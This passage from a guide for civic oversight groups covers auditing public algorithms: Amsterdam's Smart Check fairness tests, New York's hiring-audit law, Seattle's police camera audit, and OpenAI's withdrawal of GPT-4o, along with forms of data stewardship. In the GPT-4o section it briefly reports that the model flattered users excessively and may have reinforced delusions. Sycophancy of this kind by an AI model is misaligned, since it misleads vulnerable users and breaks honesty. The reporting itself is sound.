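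Better engineering can't remove this conflict completely. If the two groups differ in how many people are worth investigating, the false positive share and the false positive rate can both be equal across the groups only if the model wrongly flags no one. A more accurate model can still reduce wrong flags in both groups and narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it says that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. But a city that can't make its model more accurate has to choose which group to favour.

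Except for statistical parity, the four measures also depend on the labels. Suppose prejudice had led staff to label one in ten of the 353 "rightly" flagged non-Dutch people as worth investigating when they were not. Wrong flags would rise from 177 to 212, or 40% of all flags on non-Dutch people. The only measure on which Dutch people did worse would then show no difference.

The measures also require different records. Statistical parity requires only a count of flags. The false discovery rate and the false positive share require a fresh review of flagged cases. The false positive rate requires that review and a sample of unflagged cases. A group that wants to know the risk to honest applicants therefore has to ask for the sample of unflagged cases.

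These numbers can't show whether a difference is justified. Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, studied such measures for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* reports her conclusion that the measures can show the size of a gap, but can't determine which population to compare against or the consequences for the people who lose out. Those are questions for the people affected and their representatives, but the Participation Council had left before the city had any results to discuss.

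### Correcting the training data

The developers tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. Among applicants who had been worth investigating, they gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones. Among those with nothing to investigate, they gave more weight to non-Western applicants and less to Western ones.

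Suppose the data contains 100 Western applicants, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them worth investigating. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups appear to contain 50 cases worth investigating. The remaining 60 Western and 40 non-Western applicants get weights of 0.83 and 1.25, so they also count as 50 each. The model can no longer learn from this data that nationality is associated with being worth investigating. But reweighting adds no new facts about anyone, and it treats the two groups as equally likely to need investigating whether or not they are.

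The city's main problem seemed to be solved. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap in the false discovery rate had grown. The gap between parents and other applicants had also grown, but the city had not checked it. Its analysts also hadn't tried to correct the bias against men.

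Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal averages could hide unequal treatment within a group. Suppose the model wrongly flags 5 of 100 migrant men, 25 of 100 migrant women, and 15 of 100 non-migrants of either sex. The rate of wrongful flags is 15% for both migrants and non-migrants, yet migrant women are five times as likely as migrant men to be wrongly flagged. The city could have tested sex and migrant status together, but each further division, such as by postcode, leaves fewer people to compare.

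At this point the evidence justified testing the reweighted model on new applications, but not the city's claims in the Algorithm Register that the model was better than staff at judging which applications to investigate and so made needless investigations less common. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still lists these advantages.

### The pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the City of Amsterdam says it began in April.

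Before reweighting, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch people and men more often. After reweighting, it wrongly flagged Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people for investigation than the old process had, without being noticeably better at finding applications that needed investigating.

The threshold was probably too low, as one would expect from the training data. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but nobody has established why the bias changed direction. The developers may have overcorrected, the new applicants may have differed from earlier ones, or some of the change may have been due to chance.

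A relative figure like 22% doesn't show how easily chance could have produced the gap. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, also 22% more, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in 30. A group that receives only the percentage should ask for the counts. Even with the counts, a pilot of this size is far too small to reliably distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 12%.

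The City of Amsterdam's account is more favourable. It says the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and it describes the bias analysis as inconclusive. The city gives no figures in this summary, whereas the reporters published the tables behind their analysis, so the reporters' account of the model's performance deserves more weight. The two accounts differ less on bias than they seem to, because the measured gaps had reversed but the city still might not have been able to rule out chance.

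Accounts also differ on whether the pilot included a proper comparison. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two for bias. If so, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

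### Two readings of the outcome

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. De Koning had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model.

On one reading, the safeguards worked. The city tested for bias, disclosed the model's existence, found that it did not do what officials had hoped, and withdrew it before it could affect tens of thousands of people. The city estimated, with some uncertainty, that the project cost roughly €500,000 plus Deloitte's fee. Many operators have done less testing despite spending more. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which operators rarely do before introducing a model.

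On the other reading, the Participation Council's objection should have been enough to stop the pilot. Van der Vliet was not surprised by the result, since the Council had opposed the pilot partly because the system might discriminate. IJmker wondered whether the city could have spent the money on more staff to contact the people it was trying to reach. De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but don't claim them.

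The failed pilot doesn't prove that the Council was right in 2022. A model with good results would still have processed the data of about 970 honest people to find 30, and the Council would still have objected. The city should have asked elected politicians whether this was acceptable before it built the model, and certainly before using it on anyone.

The city could also have learned most of what it learned from the pilot without risk to applicants. It had already tested the original model on applications without acting on the flags, and it could have tested the reweighted version the same way on new applications while caseworkers carried on as usual. This would probably have exposed the reversed bias and let the city compare the model directly with the caseworkers.

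Groot Wassink's condition was also impossible to meet, because no test, whether of 1,600 people or 100,000, can make a city certain that a model doesn't discriminate. If the city and the Council had agreed before the pilot on how much more often the model could wrongly flag one group than another, both could have checked whether it stayed within that limit.

After the cancellation, the city went back to its caseworkers. Its own analysis had found that they wrongly investigated women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, calls the cancellation "a decision to go back to the analog process", along with its biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminated, and adds that the Council had always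 said so.

Berkers and Chen are right that scrapping a biased model doesn't make the remaining process fair. But an operator that wants to replace its staff with a model should have to show that the model is better, and Amsterdam could not. The city should check its caseworkers as carefully as it checked Smart Check.

In a 2024 letter to the city council, City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias altogether because everyone has it. He pointed out that a second employee checks every decision, which helps with individual mistakes but not with a prejudice both employees share. He also announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. The trial is more promising because investigators can compare what they find among people nobody suspected with what they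 find among those caseworkers picked out.

Complaints won't serve this purpose. According to the same letter, there were 301 complaints between 2021 and 2023 about how staff treated people. Only four complaints recorded since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in the description, but the city doesn't sort such complaints by type.

The Participation Council could not follow any of this up because the city council abolished it in January 2024. City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024) explains that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly. The decision doesn't mention Smart Check, and nothing in it suggests that the city was punishing the Participation Council for its opposition. The city planned a new arrangement and meanwhile consulted organisations that represent benefit recipients. But the Participation Council, which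 had first called for an end to Smart Check, no longer existed when the city council confirmed that decision on 17 April 2024. City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* now presents the Participation Council's work as an example of valuable public input, and also warns that officials will sometimes decide against what citizens have told them.

### Tests the city ran for reporters

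Most of the figures above come from tests that the reporters designed but could not run themselves. They asked for documents, code and data in January 2023, and the city quickly sent the model and its documentation. European data protection law did not allow the city to send the records of real applicants.

The reporters therefore wrote the tests and sent the code to city officials, who ran it on the real records and returned only totals. *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that, as far as Lighthouse Reports knows, this had not been done before. The city supplied counts of right and wrong flags, and of right and wrong decisions not to flag, with applicants grouped in eight ways, such as by gender, citizenship or parenthood. The counts covered the training and test data, the trial without consequences and the pilot, and the model before and after reweighting.

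An operator that tests its own system can make mistakes or invent the results. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges this, but saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, which largely agreed with the city's internal reports. The results also embarrassed the city, and an operator that invented figures would be more likely to make itself look good.

The reporters worried more about ordinary errors. The city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test sets. Its new results for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although they pointed to the same conclusions. The broad findings, such as the reversal of the bias, are therefore fairly reliable, but a difference of one or two percentage points is not.

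A group that makes a similar arrangement can protect itself by checking that the totals agree. If both breakdowns cover everyone, the flagged men and women should add up to the same number as the flagged Dutch and non-Dutch people. The group can also score invented applicants on its own copy of the model, send them to the operator, and see whether the operator returns the same scores. It can ask the operator to save the list of cases used for training and testing, and to publish a fingerprint of the data file so that later tests use the same records. An independent person should watch the run, because a determined operator could alter the real records beforehand and still pass all the other checks.

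The operator should also withhold very small counts, such as those for fewer than ten people, because they could reveal what happened to an identifiable person. Withholding them limits how far a group can investigate de Zwart's concern about combinations of characteristics, like migrant women in one postcode.

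## Judging an audit done by someone else

In Amsterdam, reporters designed the tests and the city ran them, but most oversight groups will receive a finished report, perhaps with a press release saying the system passed. Members can judge much of the report without statistical training, because the worst weaknesses are often in how the operator and the auditor set up the audit.

### Questions to ask, in order

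1. Who chose the auditor, and who paid? Operators usually pay, and that doesn't make a report worthless. But an auditor who hopes for more work from the same client has a reason to go easy, and a famous name guarantees little, as Deloitte's approval of Smart Check showed. The group should look for past contracts, shared board members and funders with something to sell.
2. What question did the auditor answer? The introduction usually states it, and the group should compare it with what the operator now claims. The watchdog that examined DWP's Advances model was assured that nationality is not a risk factor in it, which leaves open whether foreigners face more reviews.
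3. Which version did the auditor examine? The report should give at least a date and a version number. If the operator has since retrained the model or moved the threshold, the results may no longer hold.
4. What access did the auditor have? Someone who sees only the operator's totals can check the arithmetic but not the records behind it. The report should list anything the auditor asked for and didn't get.
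5. What result would have counted as a failure? German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* distinguishes an audit, which measures a company against an outside standard, from an assessment, which measures it against its own goals. Google once submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against it several times in the same period.
6. What did the auditor leave out? The gaps may be groups of people, months of data or whole parts of the system, and reports often mention them only in a footnote or near the end.
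7. Who may publish the report? If the operator can hold reports back, readers can't know how many unfavourable ones it never released. A group that has only a summary should ask for the rest.

A missing answer doesn't prove that the audit is bad. The group can write to the auditor and ask.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, and to post a summary of the results. Each summary contains an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

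Suppose a tool selects 20 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.67. If the rates were equal, the ratio would be 1.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. In American discrimination cases, people often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so 0.67 looks bad. But an employer that publishes that ratio has done what the law requires and can keep using the tool unless someone challenges its use under another law.

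Like Amsterdam's percentages, the ratio doesn't show how many people it is based on. With 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight, but with 1,000 in each, chance would be very unlikely to produce it.

The ratio also counts only the people selected. If a first screen lets through 90 of 100 women and 95 of 100 men, the ratio is a reassuring 0.95, even though the screen rejects twice as many women as men.

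Many tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the city's rules require audits to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 50 and 40 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview, even though the published ratio is 1.

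The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool can recognise a good applicant. A tool that scored applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 if enough people applied. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English.

The audits that Local Law 144 requires cover only race and gender, so an auditor could comply without comparing applicants by age. Consumer Reports mentions a tutoring company that settled claims that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60.

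As Cen and Alur explain, the city's rules also don't settle how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An employer can exclude some historical data, such as data from a particular period, if it discloses this. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the reliability of the data and the choice of groups among the law's problems. They work for Eticas.ai, an auditing firm that has built software for these audits, which gives them a commercial interest in the subject but little reason to criticize the law.

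For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports on automated hiring tools from 18 (about 5%) and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, since some may not use automated hiring tools, and the law gives employers a good deal of discretion to decide whether it covers theirs. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

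Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may perform well, but an employer that expects a bad result also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general, much as volunteers didn't represent all of Shipt's shoppers.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the department had found one. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State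 Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that he made 13 recommendations and that the department has agreed to adopt most of them. The 17 instances are only possible violations, since the employers might argue that their tools fall outside the law. But the department is probably not looking hard enough if a second reviewer found so many more.

### Seattle's police cameras

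New York's law requires independent auditors. In Seattle, people disagreed about whether one auditor was independent and whether it had been given the right question.

Seattle's Real Time Crime Center, which opened in 2025, gives police live and recorded footage from more than 500 cameras, along with software that searches for details such as vehicles, bags and clothing colours. In March 2026 Mayor Katie Wilson, who had campaigned against surveillance, put most of a planned expansion on hold. She chose the Policing Project, a nonprofit at New York University's law school, to audit the system. Barnett (2026) reports in *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center* that police told the auditors a test search for someone in grey trousers and a grey shirt had found a pigeon.

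Critics soon pointed to the project's connections. *What Is the NYU Policing Project* (Barnett, 2026) reports that police chief Shon Barnes sat on the project's advisory board. He resigned from it four days after the mayor's announcement, on the day a reporter asked her office about it. South Seattle Emerald's *Who's Keeping an Eye on Seattle's Surveillance Cameras?* adds that a former Seattle chief, Kathleen O'Toole, was still on the board. She also advised Mark43, a police software company that helps fund the project. The project ran an ethics board for Axon, which supplies Seattle's camera system, until 2022. That year, law students at the university demanded that it refuse money from companies that profit from surveillance.

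The mayor's office replied that community groups had recommended the Policing Project, which had supported tighter limits on licence plate readers than the police wanted. Barnes said that he had never attended a board meeting and that advisers had no influence on the research. The project had also cut ties with Axon over the company's plan to put armed drones in schools. In 2020 it had audited an aerial surveillance programme in Baltimore and raised serious concerns about civil rights. A federal appeals court later found the programme unconstitutional.

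The audit, which the city released on 9 November, suggests that these ties did not make the auditors timid. They made 19 recommendations, and the boldest would require police to get a warrant before using recorded footage to trace a person's past movements. They found that several police policies were unwritten or still in draft, and they called the evidence that such surveillance helps solve or prevent crime "thin". Critics were right to ask about the board and the funders, since nobody could have known the result in March, but their objection to the audit's scope turned out to matter more.

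Some critics had warned that the auditors would suggest changes to the cameras without considering whether the city should have them. In a press release, the Policing Project did describe its goal as making sure that police technologies, if used, are "used and governed responsibly". KIRO 7's *Audit identifies gaps in safeguards for Seattle’s Real-Time Crime Center* (2026) points out that the report doesn't conclude whether the centre should continue or expand.

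The auditors did not test whether the cameras work either. Barry Friedman, who founded the project, said this needs social scientists, who would have to find a control group and work out whether police could have solved the same crimes another way. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania are doing such a study for Seattle, for about $375,000. Giving the two questions to different experts is reasonable, but the city then needs both answers before it decides.

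Sundberg (2026) reports in *Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle* that the auditors did no analysis of cybersecurity. This omission is stranger, because the mayor said she had paused the expansion partly to ask hard questions about data security. The auditors also skipped licence plate readers, because the city had suspended their use to comply with a new state law.

On 10 November the mayor announced that the expansion would go ahead. She said the audit had not shown "really big gaps" that worried her, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Wilson Restarts Police Camera Expansion* (2026). She promised to carry out most of the recommendations within about six months, but her announcement left out the warrant requirement. She said police don't use the centre to track people after the fact. A police spokesman confirmed this, but no policy forbids the practice. Barnett reports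 in *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help* that Councilmember Eddie Lin wanted her to wait for the Pennsylvania study, due early in 2027.

The audit doesn't support the mayor's belief that the cameras help, though she bases it on conversations with officers and may be right. According to police figures, the centre assisted in 17 homicide cases in 2025 and helped to close ten. But the auditors found that police count a case as "support" if an analyst takes any action, such as checking one camera, even if that turns up nothing useful.

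The publication rules were better than many. The city had up to 30 days to comment on a draft, while the auditors kept final control of the text, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Mayor Katie Wilson reviewing draft of CCTV camera audit*. The city and the auditors both refused to release the draft, which is defensible if officials are correcting facts. But residents had one day to read 77 pages before the mayor announced her decision. A group negotiating a similar audit should ask for at least a month between publication and any decision that relies on the audit.

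### Audit-washing

Audit-washing means using a weak audit to make a system look acceptable. The operator gets credit for being open to scrutiny without changing anything. The German Marshall Fund warns that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst excuses the harm it was supposed to reduce.

An audit can have this effect even if the auditors are honest and severe. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, after pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. Laura Murphy, a former American Civil Liberties Union official, led it with Megan Cacace, a partner at the law firm Relman Colfax. In their final report in 2020, they called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". But they could not make Facebook change anything, and the company said it would not adopt every proposal. Rashad Robinson, president of the campaign group Color of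 Change, called the recommendations "a road map without a vehicle". The report also covered only the United States, when Facebook was being heavily criticized for its conduct in other countries.

The best defense of an imperfect audit is that it creates a record people can use against the operator. When the whistleblower Frances Haugen revealed internal documents in 2021, critics could show that Facebook's own auditors had raised some of the same problems a year earlier. In Seattle, the campaigners who lost the argument over the cameras now quote the audit. FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle moving forward with CCTV camera installation, mayor says* reports their objections that police set no limit on how long businesses keep footage from connected private cameras, and that none of the recommendations would prevent federal agencies from obtaining footage. The mayor has conceded that some risk will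 remain. Before the audit, the campaigners would have had to prove much of this themselves.

The strength of this reply depends on what the auditor publishes. The Seattle report explains how police count their successes and names missing policies, so residents can check in six months whether those policies exist. A hiring audit that consists of a few impact ratios gives an applicant almost nothing to dispute. So a group offered a weak audit should press for publication of the method, the counts and the auditor's unanswered requests, even if it can't get a better auditor. If the operator refuses all three, the group should decline to endorse the audit and publicly explain why.

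### Outside audits of AI developers

A group that reads an audit of a hiring tool or a camera network may learn little about the AI model inside it. Several laws and pledges would bring outside auditors into the companies that build such models, but the public may see only part of what the auditors find.

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. How useful they are to outsiders will depend on how much developers have to publish and how much they can redact as secret. California's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors, which a group could use to look up an auditor. That helps with the first question on the list, but the group would still have to get the audit elsewhere.

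In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A company could meet those three terms with an auditor who reports only to the board committee, and the public would not see the audit's findings.

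Earlier that month Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could see unreleased models and failures that outsiders never hear about. But the company controls their access and, if it has only promised that access, can withdraw it. The public can count on reading the evaluators' findings only if their contracts let them publish without the company's approval. Seattle's terms, which set a fixed time for comments and give the auditor final control, would be a sensible minimum.

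Even a thorough, published audit of a developer would not cover everything that matters to someone who relies on its model through another organisation. For example, the auditor may never have seen the instructions that a health service gives its chatbot.

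## Choosing a form of stewardship

Even a group that audits a system thoroughly may have to ask someone else to change it. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to Smart Check, and Seattle's auditors recommended a warrant requirement, but in both cases officials decided how to respond. Stewardship gives that decision to someone who must make it on behalf of the people who depend on the system.

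A steward has a duty to the people who depend on an AI system, the power to act for them, and an obligation to answer to them. An arrangement with only some of these can still leave people exposed. For example, a company's managers may have plenty of power and sincerely care about users, but users who can't question or replace those managers have to trust them unconditionally. An oversight group works from outside with whatever powers it has negotiated, while a steward can retrain the system, refuse a use of the data, or switch the system off. The oversight group is still needed to check the steward.

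Other writers use the word more loosely. *Data Stewardship Decoded* (Verhulst, 2025) lists four meanings: a set of skills, a job inside an organisation, an intermediary between organisations, and a set of principles. Someone with the job typically arranges for outsiders to reuse an organisation's data for public benefit. The employer can dismiss that person, but the people described in the data can't. ODI's *What are bottom-up data institutions and how do they empower people* notes that people occasionally use one term for different arrangements, so a group offered a "data trust" should check what the arrangement actually is.

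### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

ChatGPT's users learned in August 2025 how little a passive user can count on. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days (Wu 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*) when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August and removed the older model for most users. People protested within hours, and OpenAI reversed its decision within a day, though at first it restored the model only for paying customers (Techzine, *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*).

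In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called losing it without notice "a huge blow". Others objected mainly to having no say. About half of the posts that described the change as forced or imposed (16 of 31) also mentioned rights, compared with about 15% of posts that hardly mentioned a loss of choice. Lai treats this difference as suggestive because 31 posts is a very small sample. All the posts came from 381 accounts using a protest hashtag, so they can't show what most users thought.

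There was also a case for withdrawing the model. The April 2025 update had shown that GPT-4o could flatter people excessively. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes one critic's argument that the model's training had made it prone to reinforcing delusions. He saw the campaign to save it as a symptom of the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, called it "heartbreaking" that some users said nobody had ever supported them before.

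Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal of GPT-4o, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users*. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. OpenAI (2026) said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered the warmth people had missed, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people use.

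The 0.1% figure for GPT-4o use may understate the model's popularity. If only paying customers could choose GPT-4o and one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Also, 0.1% of 500 million people is half a million. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT too, on 11 March, so people who had taken the company's advice and moved to it had to move again.

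OpenAI's written policy on retiring models hasn't fully protected the businesses that build on them. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires less. On 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice for the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o, and it didn't explain the difference in the notice. A health service with a chatbot built on one of those versions has until 14 January 2027 to choose and test a replacement.

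Wu collected 61,846 posts about GPT-4o from August 2025 to March 2026. Of those that made a definite demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain and answer for its decisions, 42% called for the model to be kept or restored, and about 1% called for compensation or similar redress. These figures are provisional because a language model classified the posts and Wu has not finished checking the classifications. The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026, when one supporter proposed that OpenAI release the retired model's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods (量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026)). Releasing the weights would end users' dependence on the company, but nobody could recall the model if it turned out to harm people.

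A steward with a duty to ChatGPT's users might well have retired GPT-4o too, perhaps sooner, but it would first have had to find out who relied on the model and how losing it would affect them. Oversight groups usually focus on how to stop a harmful system and forget that stopping it can also do harm. A continuity plan should set a notice period, let people use the old and new systems side by side for a while, and let them export their records. Lai also suggests archives and optional access to older models. Some faults are too dangerous to allow any notice, so the plan needs a fallback that works the same day, such as a staffed telephone line for patients who use a health chatbot. It should also say who takes over if the steward itself runs out of money.

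### Four forms

Stewards can hold people's data, the AI system or a share of control over the company that builds it. The main forms of stewardship differ in who makes the decisions and who can remove the people who make them.

| Form | Who decides | Who can remove them | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Trustees, under written terms | A court, or members if the terms allow it | Members, grants or fees from data users |
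| Cooperative | Members and the board they elect | Members, by vote | Members, grants or sales |
| Public model | Public institutions | Government | Taxpayers |
| Trustees over a company | Trustees, by choosing directors | Depends on the trust's rules | The company |

### Data trusts

In a data trust, people pool their legal rights over their personal data, and trustees exercise those rights for them. The trustees decide how the data is used and shared (Data Trusts Initiative, 2021). Delacroix and Lawrence proposed the idea in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019). They argue that people acting alone get little from these rights, because using them takes time and knowledge and a company can easily ignore one person. Trustees for 20,000 delivery riders, for example, could request everyone's pay records at once and bargain with the platform over how it uses them.

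Delacroix and Lawrence rejected the idea of giving people ownership of their data instead. They compare data to a river that runs past many properties, where one owner's use of the water affects everyone downstream. They also think ordinary consent gives people little say, since it only lets them accept or refuse terms that someone else wrote. Trustees would owe members undivided loyalty, so they could not also serve the company they negotiate with. Members should be able to choose among many trusts with different aims and switch between them. One trust might share medical data generously with researchers, while another might refuse nearly every request.

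A trust's cost per member depends heavily on its size. One with a few staff and a lawyer might spend £300,000 a year, which is £300 each for 1,000 members but £3 each for 100,000. A small trust will therefore look for outside money, and if its trustees rely on fees from companies that use the data, they have a reason to approve those companies' requests.

A trust can also exercise only the rights its members have. European law doesn't generally let people erase data that a public body needs for its official tasks, so claimants who joined a trust could not use it to withdraw their files from a benefits model or to change the model's threshold. A trust is much more useful to people who want to bargain with companies or supply data for research than to people who depend on a government agency.

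### Sidewalk Toronto

The best-known attempt to create a data trust ended before the trust was set up. In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, and Waterfront Toronto, a public agency, started planning a district on Toronto's waterfront where sensors would record how people used the streets. Asking people for consent each time they crossed a road would have been impractical, so in October 2018 Sidewalk Labs proposed an independent trust to control data collected in public places.

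Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario who was advising Sidewalk Labs, resigned that month. She had wanted everyone collecting data in the district to remove identifying details immediately, but learned that the company could not make others do this. The full plan, published in June 2019, called the new body an Urban Data Trust but said it would not legally be a trust. A board of five would have ruled on requests to collect data, including those from Sidewalk Labs.

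The proposal fell short on almost every test of stewardship. Without a legal trust, the board would not have owed residents the loyalty that trust law demands. Its power covered sensors in shared spaces but left out much of the data that people would give to apps and services. Residents would not have elected the board. Above all, the company that wanted the data had designed the board meant to restrain it. Delacroix and Lawrence envisioned roughly the opposite process, in which people first pool their rights and then send trustees to negotiate.

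Sidewalk Labs dropped its proposed data trust in October 2019 under pressure from Waterfront Toronto, and responsibility for the data stayed with public authorities. It abandoned the project in May 2020, blaming economic uncertainty in the pandemic, so nobody knows how the trust's board would have behaved. A good board might have protected residents better than the patchy rules that cover street sensors elsewhere, but residents had no reason to rely on getting one.

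### Cooperatives and commons

Members of a cooperative own it and normally have one vote each, whatever they contribute. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative for health data, works this way. A commons is a looser arrangement in which a community manages something it shares, as Wikipedia's editors do. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes a commons, where the community makes its own decisions, from a trust, where trustees make them on its behalf. The essay cites a review of 80 projects that claimed to involve the public in AI, most of which only consulted people about narrow details. The essay recommends giving communities authority over a system after launch, when the developers' workshops have usually ended.

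Its author's team is trying this in Malawi, where community councils are supposed to oversee the data, updates and use of a system that takes crisis reports by voice. Travel, translation and payments to participants cost more than a typical AI development budget. The councils may be too slow for an emergency, so they would need to agree beforehand which decisions staff can make alone. A project can also work well for two years and then collapse when the grant for its meetings runs out.

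Voting doesn't guarantee that a cooperative represents its members. If 300 of 10,000 members attend the annual meeting, 151 of them can replace the board. That is useful when the board has done badly, but it also lets a well-organised minority take over. A cooperative could reduce this risk by allowing postal votes and choosing a few board members by lot.

*AI as commons* (Kostakis and Tympas, 2025) argues that small specialised models have made community control of AI affordable. It cites Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that trained its own model to help revive the Māori language. It also mentions a YouTuber who ran several models at home, but running existing models is much easier than building one or keeping it safe for patients. The paper's warning about free software is more persuasive. Volunteers wrote much of the software that large technology companies run on, and many never shared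 in the profits, so a community that publishes its model under an open licence may supply a company it hoped to avoid.

### Public models

In September 2025, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model built as a public service. They published the weights and documented the training data and methods, so auditors can examine the model without asking permission. A health service could also keep a copy and go on using it after the institutes stopped supporting the model, which GPT-4o's users could not do.

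Training a large model takes a supercomputer, which a tenants' union can't afford. A government can pay for one, but it can also cut the budget or shift to other priorities, and voters seldom choose a government based on its language model. People in other countries who use Apertus, Switzerland's public model, have no vote in Swiss elections.

Publishing a model also does not control what operators do with it. A landlord could build a tool on Apertus that rejects tenants unfairly, and the Swiss institutes might never hear of it. Public ownership does not make an institution a steward either. DWP, a public body, withheld most of the facts claimants would need to judge its Advances model.

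### Trustees with power over a company

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them choose some of its directors and, over time, a majority of them. They also choose their own successors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

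This gives the trustees more power over an AI developer than any data trust could have, since directors can dismiss a chief executive. But the trustees' duty is to the company's stated mission of benefiting humanity in the long run. Someone who relies on Claude at work has no claim on them and can't remove them. A trustee could sincerely believe that retiring a popular model serves humanity, and the model's users would then be in the same position as GPT-4o's users.

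Formal powers may also prove hard to use. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Trustees who might have to overrule a company need support from regulators, staff or the public in advance.

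### Making the company itself a fiduciary

A simpler proposal leaves the system with the company but changes the company's legal duties. A fiduciary is someone the law requires to put another person's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the law professor Jack Balkin argued that online companies should owe their users duties of this kind. Like patients with their doctors, users depend on these companies, can't see what they do, and hand over sensitive information because the companies present themselves as trustworthy.

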